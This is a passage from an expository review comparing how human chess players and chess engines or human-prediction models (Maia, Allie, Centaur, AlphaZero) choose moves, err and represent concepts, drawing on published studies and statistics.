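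A model's written assessments may have little effect on its choice, however. Researchers could check this by changing some assessments before the model chooses, for example by replacing a favourable comment on 1.e4 with an unfavourable one. If the model played 1.e4 just as often, it had not been using the assessments, and the test would not show how memory affects its choices.

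## Do people and engines make the same mistakes?

Shared mistakes are better evidence of shared reasoning than shared good moves. Two people who add the same column of figures should get the same total, but if they get the same wrong total, they probably have something in common. One may have copied the other, or both may have forgotten to carry the same digit. In chess, any competent method will find that 1.e4 is a good first move, but far fewer methods will lead to the same bad move in the same position.

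People and engines seem to make different mistakes. But engines are much stronger, which would change their mistakes even if they reasoned like people.

### Counting shared errors

A person and an engine will often be right together simply because each is usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for comparing two people who rate the same things. Suppose two deciders are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are right or both are wrong is:

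expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is then:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the two are right and wrong together only as often as chance predicts. A kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same cases, and a negative kappa means they fail together less often than chance predicts.

If an engine finds a good move in 95% of positions and a person does so in 80%, chance alone would make them both right or both wrong in 77% of positions (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20). If the actual figure is 81%, kappa is (0.81 − 0.77)/(1 − 0.77), or only 0.17.

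The 81% agreement and the kappa of 0.17 are both hard to interpret. In 1,000 positions, this engine errs 50 times and the person 200 times, so chance alone would produce ten shared errors. Agreement of 81% means they share 30, three times as many. Kappa could not have exceeded 0.35 here, because the person makes at least 150 errors that the engine does not. A large gap in strength therefore keeps kappa low even if every engine error is also a human one.

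Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to compare people with neural networks that recognise images. Both sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as cars and dogs. On 1,280 pictures that combined one object's shape with another's surface texture, the average kappa between two people was 0.33. It was 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, also scored 0.07 with people but 0.71 with ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. The networks may have agreed with each other partly because they all learned from the same collection of images.

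The kappa between two people is 0.33, so people don't make the same errors very consistently. The kappa between a person and an engine should be compared with that figure, not with 1.

Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. For example, two sorting programs can produce the same list every time by different steps. "Necessary" seems too strong when errors come from lapses of attention, because a person who took the same test twice with the same strategy might fail on different items.

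### Some positions are hard for everyone

Two players can have a kappa well above zero even if they choose their moves independently. Suppose half of the positions are easy and both players always get them right. In the harder half, each player is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. Each is right in 80% of positions overall, so the expected agreement is 68%. Their actual agreement is 76%, which gives a kappa of 0.25. This is higher than the kappa in the example of the engine and the person, and it arises only because some positions are easier than others.

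In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017) found that the difficulty of a position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. They studied endgames with at most six pieces, which computers have solved completely, and counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs in fast online games and 880,000 by top players in tournaments.

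Two of the measures of difficulty were the number of legal moves and the number of those that were blunders. A player who moves at random will also err more often when more of the legal moves are blunders, so people's errors would probably show some consistency even if they moved at random.

A better baseline would estimate the chance of an error separately for each position. Regan (2026), in *Doing Science Faithfully*, describes a model that could help with this. Regan, a computer scientist who investigates cheating at chess, uses it to estimate how often a player with a given rating should match an engine's choices. If p₁ is the probability that the player chooses the best move, another move has this probability:

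probability = p₁^k

The exponent k is 1 for a move as good as the best and rises as the move gets worse. If the best move has a probability of 50%, a move with k = 2 has a probability of 25%, and one with k = 3 has 12.5%. A player who matches the engine far more often than the model predicts may have been copying it. Researchers could similarly check whether a person and an engine share more errors than expected from the difficulty of the positions.

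Researchers should also check whether the person and the engine made the same wrong move. Kappa is calculated only from whether each move was right or wrong, so a person who gives away a rook and an engine that misplaces a pawn in the same position count as agreeing.

The large comparisons of people with chess engines examine how big the errors are and when they happen, but don't report kappa. Most use a strong engine to identify mistakes. As Anderson and colleagues point out, an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, and it is then hard to call the lower-rated move a mistake.

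### Errors grow in lopsided games

Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, analysed 726,120 positions from human tournament games played between 2010 and 2012, leaving out the first eight turns of each game. They compared these games with games between engines that had as much thinking time as players in a world championship. They measured the error in each move by its centipawn loss, as judged by a strong engine.

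People made their smallest errors in balanced positions, and their average error grew roughly in proportion to the advantage either side held. The relative growth was about half as large in engine games, and the errors of engines that were ahead were hardly larger than in balanced positions. Among people, the relative growth was much the same at different skill levels, so the pattern isn't limited to weaker players.

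One psychological explanation is that people judge differences relative to what they already have. Tversky and Kahneman found that many people would make a trip to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but not on a $125 one. Half a pawn may seem important in an even game but trivial to a player who is a rook ahead. *Daniel Kahneman 1934 2024* (2024) makes the same comparison using several thousand games by players rated near 2,200.

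The rational reading comes from a 2013 student paper at Princeton by L. Stedile. It starts from the relationship between a position's value and the player's expected score. One of the curves that Regan and colleagues fitted to human games is equivalent to this, where v is the player's advantage in centipawns:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.0076v))

Losing 50 centipawns lowers the expected score by about nine percentage points in an even position, but by less than four when the player is three pawns ahead. Players can therefore take more risk in lopsided positions. A losing player might set a trap that a human opponent could miss, even though a strong engine would count the move as an error.

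Regan and colleagues tested this idea using rating differences between opponents. A 150-point rating advantage makes up for a disadvantage of slightly more than a pawn on Stockfish's scale. If players took risks according to their chance of winning, the stronger player should be most careful when about a pawn behind, where both players' chances are equal. But players made their smallest errors in positions that the engine rated as equal, whether their opponent was stronger or weaker. Regan and colleagues take this as support for the psychological reading.

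The test counts against the rational reading, but not decisively. Players may decide how much risk to take based on the position, without adjusting for ratings. The centipawn scale also makes errors in lopsided games look more serious than they are, because losing the same number of centipawns changes the likely result less than in an even game.

This problem with the scale affects people more than engines. A player who is far ahead may choose a simple, safe win over a move with a higher engine score. A traditional engine picks the move with the highest score, even if several moves win easily, and the engine that judges its moves uses a similar scale. Engines' small errors when ahead may therefore reflect what they are built to maximise. People and engines would still be choosing differently, but this would not show that people misjudge the position.

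### The disadvantage of having to move

Regan and colleagues found that, in positions with the same engine value, human players scored 2 to 3 percentage points less when it was their turn than when it was their opponent's. One would expect the opposite, since the player to move can choose among many options. In one fitted curve, the player to move in an exactly equal position had an expected score of about 48%. The effect did not appear in engine games.

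Regan and colleagues suggest that the player to move has the first chance to blunder. About 4% of human moves were large mistakes. A decisive mistake in an even game lowers the player's expected score by about half a point, so a 4% risk of one would lower it by about 2 percentage points.

Engines' greater strength is enough to explain why they don't show this effect. They make very few large mistakes, so they lose almost nothing by having to move first. The effect was somewhat larger for weaker human players, as we would expect if strength explains the difference. This difference is therefore weak evidence about whether people and engines share heuristics.

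### People steer towards forcing positions

A position is forcing if one move is clearly better than the rest, for instance because every other move loses quickly. Regan and colleagues found more forcing positions in people's games than in engines' games. They also found more in "freestyle" tournaments, where people could consult engines as much as they liked but made the final decision, than in engines' games.

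To measure how forcing a set of games was, they used an earlier version of Regan's model to predict how often a player rated 2,500 would choose the engine's first choice. A higher figure means that the best move tends to stand out more. They also estimated the players' strength from the quality of their moves:

| Games | Number of games | Estimated rating | Predicted match with the engine's first choice |
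|---|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–2008 | 84 | 2,985 | 50.0% |
| People with engines, 2007–2008 | 129 | 3,106 | 54.5% |
| Engines alone, TCEC 2013 | 90 | 3,083 | 48.0% |

The human teams and the 2013 engines were about equally strong, but their predicted matches differ by 6.5 percentage points, so strength alone cannot explain the gap. Game length cannot explain it either, because the gap was still 6 points when the researchers ignored everything after move 60.

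The openings might explain part of the difference, since TCEC's were preset and sharper openings can lead to more forcing positions later. The 129 team games also came from three finals with ten teams each, so a few teams that preferred sharp play could have influenced the result. Still, the difference is fairly good evidence that people changed the style of play even when engines supplied much of the analysis.

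If people prefer forcing positions, they would also agree with engines more often, because a sample of human games would contain many decisions that convergence can explain.

### Who keeps the tension?

Chess players say there is tension when pieces threaten one another but neither side has captured yet. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, turned this idea into a number. They represent a position as a network whose points are the pieces and the contested empty squares. A line joins a piece to:

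- an enemy piece that it can capture
- a friendly piece that it defends, meaning that it could recapture if an enemy took that piece
- an empty square where it could capture an enemy piece that moved there.

A line between two pieces counts double if the relationship goes both ways. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records these lines. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches certain directions. The tension always lies between the average number of lines per point and the highest number at any point. It is 2 if one piece attacks four others and there are no other lines, and 4 if five points all have lines to each other. The measure is higher for a dense cluster of threats than for a single piece that attacks many others.

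Cerioli and colleagues compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 TCEC games between Stockfish and Leela. In both groups, tension rose steeply for about 15 moves by each side, stayed high until about move 30, and then fell. Tension peaked higher in the human games but fell sooner and faster. The engines kept more pieces on the board.

People exchanged more pieces than engines did, but tension per piece was higher in human games throughout, so human positions were not simpler in every way.

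People and engines do differ in the opening phase, but it is hard to say why. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that the human peak is higher because players follow known opening theory into positions full of threats, then simplify once they have to calculate for themselves. If so, the peak comes partly from known theory rather than each player's own judgment. But the researchers did not identify when each player left known theory, which would have tested the explanation directly.

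The early part of the engine curve also reflects the TCEC organisers' choice of openings. Engine games quickly moved away from equality on Stockfish's scale, while human games stayed close to it during the opening. The organisers prefer lopsided lines, which would produce this difference, so the difference is weak evidence about which openings engines would choose themselves.

Greater strength could explain much of the later difference. Cerioli and colleagues added up the tension over the first 75 moves by each side and found that the total rose roughly in line with rating among players rated from 1,000 to 2,700. The total was also higher in games with more thinking time, and when Stockfish played itself at greater search depths. Players who can calculate further may have less need to simplify, and engines would then be an extreme case of a human trend.

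But these totals may partly reflect game length. Engine games were longer on average, and if a game stops adding to the total when it ends, longer games will score higher even with the same tension at each move. Strength also doesn't explain why people reached the higher peak. Cerioli has since extended the measure to Go in *AI versus humans in complex games*, which could show whether the human peak depends on chess openings.

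### An engine of human strength

In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020) removed most of the difference in strength between the engine and the human players by limiting Stockfish 8 to a search depth of 12, which gave it a rating of about 2,700. The human players were professionals rated between 2,500 and 2,880. The researchers evaluated both with a stronger version of Stockfish, which had a search depth of 21 and a rating of about 3,150.

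The weakened engine chose a move in each position a person had faced. If the person's move lost 10 centipawns and the engine's lost 25, the person did better by 15. The study covered 106,391 moves from about 2,000 games. It left out each player's first 15 moves because players often prepare these in advance, so its results apply to play after the opening.

Zegners and colleagues treat the weakened engine as a benchmark for bounded rationality because its calculation is limited. They called the benchmark simply "rational" in an earlier version of the paper, *On the Causes and Consequences of Deviations from Rational Behavior*. The later name is more accurate, but the engine's limits still differ from a person's. It searches to a fixed depth in every position, while a person may follow one line a long way and ignore most of the others.

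People and the engine did equally well on 60% of moves, though they did not necessarily choose the same ones. The table shows how different circumstances changed the chance that the person did better or worse than the engine, in percentage points. The first two rows are relative to a roughly balanced position:

| Circumstance | Person did better | Person did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by more than half a pawn | +0.1 | +7.9 |
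| Behind by more than half a pawn | +3.1 | −2.5 |
| One more hour left on the clock | +3.9 | −2.5 |
| Ten more moves already played | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Ten more seconds for the strong engine to analyse the position | +1.2 | +1.5 |

(The changes of 0.1 are too small to distinguish from zero.)

Departures from the benchmark were therefore not always mistakes. People who were behind more often played a better move than the engine, and less often a worse one. But when they did make mistakes, these seem to have been large. On a measure that also counted the size of errors, being behind slightly lowered average performance. This makes the result easier to reconcile with Regan and colleagues' finding that errors grow steeply when players are losing.

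Some departures may be deliberate. The engine chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, but a person can choose a move that a tired opponent will find hard to answer. Zegners and colleagues accept this possibility and say their results cannot identify the mechanism. Deliberate traps could explain some of the moves the judge rated as worse. They are less likely to explain the moves it rated as better, because its ratings give no credit for fooling the opponent.

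Zegners and colleagues also suggest that intuition gives people an advantage, because faster moves were better on average. They write in their abstract that faster moves departed from the benchmark more often, but their detailed results show the opposite. Each extra minute of thought was associated with 2.2 percentage points more departures, most of them for the worse. Players probably think longer when they are struggling, so faster moves may have been better because those decisions were easier for a person. The study adjusted for complexity, but measured it by how long the strong engine needed to analyse the position.

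This comparison lacks a human baseline, as does Levene and Bar-Ilan's study of opening books. Two grandmasters of equal strength might also do equally well on only 60% of moves. A baseline would also show whether players with different ratings, opponents and styles change in the same way when ahead or behind.

### Different mistakes from the same heuristic

The best evidence here against shared reasoning comes from comparing people and engines of similar strength. A person and an engine can play equally well and still differ in how forcing their games are and in how their performance changes when they are ahead, so they are unlikely to share the whole procedure for choosing a move.

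People and engines could share a heuristic and still make different mistakes. Suppose that a person and an engine both value a rook at five pawns. In some positions a rook is trapped and worth much less. The engine may detect this by searching several moves ahead, while the person relies on the usual value and makes a bad exchange.

A shallower search would give the engine less chance to correct such a heuristic. *A Chess Firewall at Zero* (2016) sorts human blunders by whether an engine detects them at depths of 5, 10, 15 or 20, counting any move that loses at least 150 centipawns as a blunder. If an engine detects a blunder only at depth 20, a search to depth 10 may miss it too. Researchers could check whether the shallow engine chooses the same bad move, then change one part of its evaluation, such as the value of a rook. If the engine stopped choosing that move, they would know which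 heuristic had caused the error.

If researchers traced a shallow engine's error to a misleading heuristic, they would still need evidence that a person's matching error had the same cause. They could look for other positions where that heuristic is misleading and see whether the person and the engine both go wrong there more often than the difficulty of the positions predicts. The engine should not be one trained to reproduce human errors, because it could make the same mistakes by imitation.

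## Does a model trained to predict human choices reason as people do?

Developers have trained some chess programs to play the moves people play. On fast online games from September 2026, the best of these programs predicted the player's move in about 57% of positions, while Stockfish limited to the player's rating did so in 24 to 40%. Some of these programs also predict how long people think and how often they blunder when short of time. But this agreement is weak evidence of shared reasoning, because a network can learn to reproduce the results of human thinking without going through the same steps.

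### How Maia learned to predict people

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, sorted Lichess games into bands of 100 rating points. They trained nine versions of Maia, one for each band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's first choice is the move the person played. Maia scored 46 to 52.9%, Leela at most 46%, and Stockfish 33 to 41%. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players close to its rating band.

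Weakening Stockfish by limiting its search depth did not make it choose moves more like a person. Its highest match rate with human moves was 39.1% at a depth of 1, 35.4% at a depth of 5 and 41.1% at a depth of 15. Every version matched players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100, so even the weakest version did not play like a weak human player.

Maia's moves matched a strong engine's more often than they matched those of the people it imitated. The version for players rated 1900 chose the same move as the strongest Leela in 63% of positions, but matched at most 52.9% of people's moves. One likely reason is that people's mistakes are scattered over many moves, so the most common human move is often a good one. A model that always picks the most common move therefore leaves out most of the mistakes.

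### From Maia to the models of 2026

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as an input. In the same year, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, introduced Allie, which treats a game as a sequence of moves and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. They trained it on 91 million games. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, then introduced Maia-3 and compared it with the earlier models on the Allie test set, which has 884,049 positions from online blitz games:

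| Model | Parameters | Uses earlier moves | Searches ahead | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | yes | no | 57.1% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | yes | yes | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | yes | no | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | yes | no | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | no | 52.0% |
| Original Maia, closest rating band | 92 million | no | no | 51.6% |

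Two comparisons from autumn 2026 show that accuracy has risen little since. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, built a model on Maia-3's design that also uses the players' clocks as input. It scored 57.88% under Maia-3's usual test conditions, against 57.46% for Maia-3. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, found that three models statistically tied on 28,000 blitz positions. A new version of Allie scored 57.5%, and Maia-3 and Marcus's own Chessbook-1 each scored 57.3%. Marcus has an interest in the result, but a tie gives little reason to suspect bias.

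### Why no model can reach 100%

People in the same position choose different moves, so even a perfect model of their habits would often guess wrong. In the human games that Levene and Bar-Ilan counted, 44.4% began with 1.e4. A model that always predicts 1.e4 would be right in 44.4% of those games, and it couldn't do better without information about the players. The highest possible accuracy is therefore:

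ceiling = average, over all positions, of the share of people who choose the most popular move

A good model can also match people more often than they match each other. Two randomly chosen human games from that collection begin with the same move about 34% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the model. This happens whenever people choose some moves more often than others, because the model always picks the most common move and a second person sometimes doesn't. But a player who opened every game with 1.e4 would show none of the variety that people show as a group.

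Marcus also reports a measure that rewards a model for matching the variety in people's moves, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the moves they played. On the first move, a model that gave 1.e4 a probability of 100% would score zero, because people also play other moves. A model that matched the human shares exactly would get the best possible score, about 28.5%. The three models in Marcus's blitz comparison scored between 27.3% and 27.9% over all their positions, so scores that look low can come from quite good predictions.

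Monroe and colleagues distinguish between errors that a better model could avoid and errors that come from the inconsistency of human play. They suggest that weak players are easy to model but inconsistent, so accuracy levels off at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting them takes more chess skill. Marcus's figures fit this account. The best score was 48.5% for players rated 600 to 1000 and 63.5% for those above 2600. The new Allie has about 70 times as many parameters as Maia-3 but only tied with it, which suggests that both are near the highest accuracy possible with the information they use.

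More information can raise that ceiling. Giving a small version of Maia-3 the seven previous positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, but giving it 31 brought no further gain. The earlier positions helped most with weaker players, perhaps because they reflect a player's plans and habits.

### The usual test leaves out the opening

The standard tests of human likeness skip each side's first five moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg dropped them to avoid most memorised openings, and Zhang and colleagues did the same for the Allie test set. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on these moves but didn't test it on them. The headline accuracy figures therefore don't cover White's first move, where Levene and Bar-Ilan had by far the most data and found some of their closest agreement.

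Leaving these moves out makes sense because a model could match them just by storing common sequences, but it removes only part of the memorised opening. The tournament players in Chassy and Gobet's study left known theory after about 14 to 18 single moves on average, depending on their rating, so the tests probably still include several moves per game that players had memorised.

Moves that are easy to memorise are not always easy to predict. *Otter* (Kumar, 2026) tested a model on all phases of longer online games. The model matched the players' choices for 52.1% of the first ten single moves, 55.8% of moves in the middle of the game and 62.5% in the endgame. A network may have stored every common opening and still be unable to predict whether a particular player prefers 1.e4 or 1.d4.

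Otter uses the last 20 moves and the clock. Without either, its overall accuracy was 47.6%. Adding the earlier moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding the clock raised it to 55.2%. The two together helped even more in the first ten single moves, where accuracy rose from 39.5% to 52.1%. Kumar suggests that even a few moves reveal a player's favourite openings and style. This seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because after 1.e4 c5 the board already shows which moves the players made. The version without earlier moves may have been bad at recognising opening positions, and a list of moves may have made them easier to look up.

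Language models seem to benefit from familiar sequences too. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, gave several kinds of model a description of an opening and a position from it, and language models reconstructed the opening best. The form of the input may also matter a lot. When Pleiss and colleagues described well-known positions to GPT-3.5, 63% of its moves were illegal. But when Zhang and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the moves of each game in the standard notation used by chess books and websites, it matched people's moves more often than Maia-2 did.

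### Thinking time and time trouble

Allie also predicts how long a person will think. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with people's actual times, so they account for about half the variation. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human player resigned, and in 0.1% of the others.

Allie's network does the same amount of calculation whether it predicts that a player will think for one second or thirty, so these predictions do not show that Allie needs more steps where people need more time. One version of Allie does search longer when it predicts that a player would think longer, but only because its developers programmed it to.

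Allie's pauses also showed that it was a machine. Players complained that it sometimes took a long time to move when there was only one reasonable move. Dziwniel and Lu fixed part of this problem by predicting a separate time for each possible move, so that an obvious recapture can be quick and a risky sacrifice slow. The average error was 2.33 seconds when the prediction used the move the person played as well as the position, and 3.75 seconds when it used only the position.

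Time trouble is a harder test because a model has to reproduce a change in people's play. Dziwniel and Lu trained two nearly identical networks, only one of which had information about the clock. They sampled moves from each network's probabilities and evaluated them with Stockfish. People's average loss rose from 60 centipawns when they had plenty of time to 136 when they had less than 5% of their starting time left. At that point, the average loss of the network with clock information was within 1.4 centipawns of people's, while the other network's was 14.9 centipawns lower than people's.

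The researchers also kept the positions fixed and changed only the information about time. They used 183,426 positions in which people really had been in time trouble:

| Player | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
| Network with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Network without a clock | 9.5% |
| Network with the clock changed to show plenty of time | 9.0% |

This is good evidence that the clock itself changes the network's choices, because the positions were the same each time. It does not show that the network and the people made the same blunders, since the comparison covers only how often each blundered.

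Choosing moves at random in this way also affects how often a model blunders. Kumar reports that Otter predicts too few blunders, and says this is unavoidable for a model that predicts the most common move. Suppose 80% of players find a sound move and the other 20% make ten different blunders, 2% each. A model that always plays the most common move will never blunder here, but one that plays each move as often as people do will blunder 20% of the time.

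### The same mistake for a different reason

People in time trouble blunder partly because they have less time to calculate. Dziwniel and Lu's network matches the human blunder rate for a different reason. It runs through the same layers whatever the clock shows, but it has learned that people with three seconds left play worse, so it plays worse when its input shows three seconds left.

Weak play can also have a different cause in a model than in a person. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined positions where Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. Information about threats and other chess concepts was equally easy to read from the network's internal activity at every rating. Retraining only the last layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14% to 83%. So the low rating setting seems to change how Maia-2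 uses this information, while a beginner who makes the same blunder may never have noticed the threat. The researchers did not test what beginners notice, so the causes could still be similar in some cases.

A model's accuracy with or without search is weak evidence of how people choose moves, because a network can learn which moves calculation tends to produce. The findings on search are also mixed. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that letting Maia look ahead reduced its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while Zhang and colleagues found that search helped Allie predict players rated 2300 and above. These two results are consistent with some psychological evidence that ordinary players rely on recognition and experts calculate. But Maia-3 predicts people better than Allie without searching at all, and its largest gains are among very strong players, even though grandmasters do calculate.

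Search improved Allie's play much more than its ability to match people's moves. Against opponents rated around 2500, it performed like a player rated 2136 without search and 2528 with it, while its overall move-matching accuracy rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%. A few serious mistakes can lose many games while barely changing an average over hundreds of thousands of positions. Two players can therefore match people's moves equally often and still differ greatly in something as basic as how reliably they avoid losing a piece.

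### Centaur and human choices outside chess

Centaur applies the same approach to psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who published it in *Nature* in 2025, started with Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta. They trained it further with QLoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a much smaller set of added ones (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026). Their data covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks (Pirolli, 2025, in *Not Even Wrong*).

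Centaur predicted people's choices better than both the original Llama and existing cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) notes that it also did so on tasks outside its training data. Success on new tasks is better evidence that Centaur reasons as people do than success on familiar ones, because it could not have stored people's answers to them. But a new task can still resemble tasks the model has learned from, just as a new chess game usually begins with familiar moves.

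Binz and colleagues first presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition, though Pirolli notes that they softened this claim in the published version. Pirolli argues that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind and towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". On this view, even if Centaur predicted choices perfectly, psychologists would still lack an account of the memory, attention and reasoning that produced them.

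The main experimental challenge came from Liu and Ding (2025). In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, they altered or removed the instructions in tasks that Centaur had learned. If Centaur's predictions stay accurate without the instructions, they must depend on something else. For example, if people repeat their previous answer 70% of the time, a model can predict 70% of their answers without seeing the question.

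Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes another test, in which Liu and Ding added the instruction "Please choose option A" to multiple-choice questions. A person who understood this would choose A every time, whatever the usual answer was. Liu and Ding concluded from their tests that Centaur has a fundamental limitation in understanding instructions. Ding told Live Science that such shortcuts can go unnoticed when the training and test data share the same patterns.

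This is a serious problem for the claim that Centaur models how people understand a task. It matters less for predicting choices in ordinary experiments, where nobody swaps the instructions. Maia has a similar limit. A person told to lose as quickly as possible can start giving away pieces at once, but Maia would keep predicting normal moves because it has no input for the instruction.

Other critics pointed to abilities that people lack. Science (2025) reported that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. A theory of human memory has to explain why people forget, so these results count strongly against Centaur as a general model of the mind. They are weaker evidence against its predictions in tasks that require little memory, such as choosing between two gambles. Some researchers who doubt the model still value the dataset.

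### What good predictions are useful for

A model that predicts people well can stand in for them under the conditions in which researchers have tested it. A chess coach could use Maia-3 to estimate how many players rated 1500 would fall for a trap in a blitz game, without finding hundreds of players to try it on. The estimate would be less reliable for a player with two seconds left, because Maia-3's training data leave out time trouble. In such positions, Dziwniel and Lu's largest model was 4.9 percentage points more accurate than Maia-3, and shuffling the clock information between positions removed 4.3 points of that advantage.

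It is also unclear how well these models predict human moves in unfamiliar positions. Allie's first choice was legal in 99.9% of positions from games of random moves, and in 96.6% of those where the player was in check, so it had learned more than a list of common games. But a legal move is not necessarily one a person would play. The first moves of people new to Chess960, which Salant and colleagues collected, would be a better test.

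Predictive models can also help researchers find explanations. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Binz and colleagues later used Centaur to improve simpler models that people can understand. They started with one for a single task and refined it repeatedly until it predicted choices nearly as well as Centaur. Centaur's accuracy showed how much of people's behaviour the simpler model had yet to explain.

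Chess researchers could do the same with Maia-3, and they already have simple models to start from. In *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) turned textbook advice about openings into small programs that track things like control of the centre, early queen moves and castling. A standard learning method then predicts people's moves from the programs' output. Skidanov and colleagues report that this predicts intermediate players' moves better than Maia does. If so, the textbook principles help predict people's choices, but players might still follow them out of habit, without thinking about them.

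Suppose Maia-3 correctly predicts many moves that such a model misses, and that in most of these cases the player has just lost a piece and can recapture. A researcher might add the rule "consider recapturing first". Even if that improved the predictions, the rule would still be only a hypothesis about how people choose. To test it, the researcher could ask players to think aloud and see whether they usually mention the recapture first, including in positions where another move is better.

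## Do the internal workings match?

Researchers can test for shared reasoning most directly by examining the numbers a chess network computes to choose a move, but the results are easy to overstate. A network may represent a human concept such as king safety without using it to choose moves. Or it may use the concept but combine it with others in steps that no person follows.

Researchers have found many human concepts inside chess networks and shown that the networks use some of the information they represent. But nobody has shown that a network and a person go through the same steps.

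### Reading concepts out of AlphaZero

A neural network processes a position in layers. Each layer uses the numbers from the previous layer to compute new ones, and these numbers are called activations. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each, and no activation is labeled with what it represents.

McGrath and colleagues searched these activations with probes, simple models that predict a given concept from a network's internal activity. They treated a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. Some concepts were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function, which scores features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move).

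The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games, calculated each concept's value and recorded AlphaZero's activations. They then trained a separate probe for each concept, on each layer of each saved copy of the network. For a concept with a numerical score, the probe is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, z₁, z₂ and so on:

predicted score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to bring the predictions close to the true scores. A penalty on the total size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the layer. The probe has to be this simple because a more powerful one could compute the concept itself from the positions of the pieces.

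McGrath and colleagues tested the probes on 30,000 new positions with this measure:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

Perfect predictions give an r² of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. The researchers also trained probes on the raw input, which describes the board before the network has processed it. If a probe does just as well there, the network has not made the concept any easier to read. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, a task at which they should fail.

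After 64,000 training steps, probes on the middle layers predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. Other probes detected whether a player could capture the opponent's queen or was about to be checkmated.

Many concepts involving pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, were hard to recover. AlphaZero may not represent these concepts. But there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe that can use only a few activations may miss information spread over many squares.

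Convergence is a good explanation for at least some of these concepts, because any strong player has to know who is ahead, and Stockfish's score estimates this. Also, the match is with a programmer's formula, which may differ from what a grandmaster notices.

### What a probe cannot show

McGrath and colleagues stress that a probe detects a correlation. It may detect something that usually accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself, and it does not show whether the network uses the information. For example, if kings in danger usually have few pawns in front of them, a probe for king safety could succeed by detecting missing pawns. It could succeed even on new positions, as long as the correlation held.

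The probe's largest errors also showed a difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. In 12 of the positions with the most extreme errors, the predicted score was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search will play it. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. Two programs can therefore divide the work between evaluation and search differently even when r² is high.

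Most of these tests also used ordinary chess positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a network rated 2,750 in ordinary chess that drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the starting pieces are shuffled. A concept that a probe can detect in familiar positions may be unavailable or unhelpful to the network in shuffled ones.

### Piece values first, king safety later

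McGrath and colleagues also asked how well human concepts predict AlphaZero's estimate of the result. They first used only the difference in how many pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens each side had. The weights that gave the best predictions approached textbook values after about 128,000 training steps.

They then repeated the analysis with broader concepts. Material, the total value of the pieces, began to predict AlphaZero's estimate after about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps.

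Kramnik reached a similar conclusion before seeing these results, by looking at games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the copy from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 mainly because it understood material better, and that the copy from 64,000 steps stood out for its understanding of king safety.

Human beginners also learn piece values early. But almost any learner would benefit from learning them first, so this order probably has more to do with chess than with any similarity between people and AlphaZero.

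### Finding features without a list of concepts

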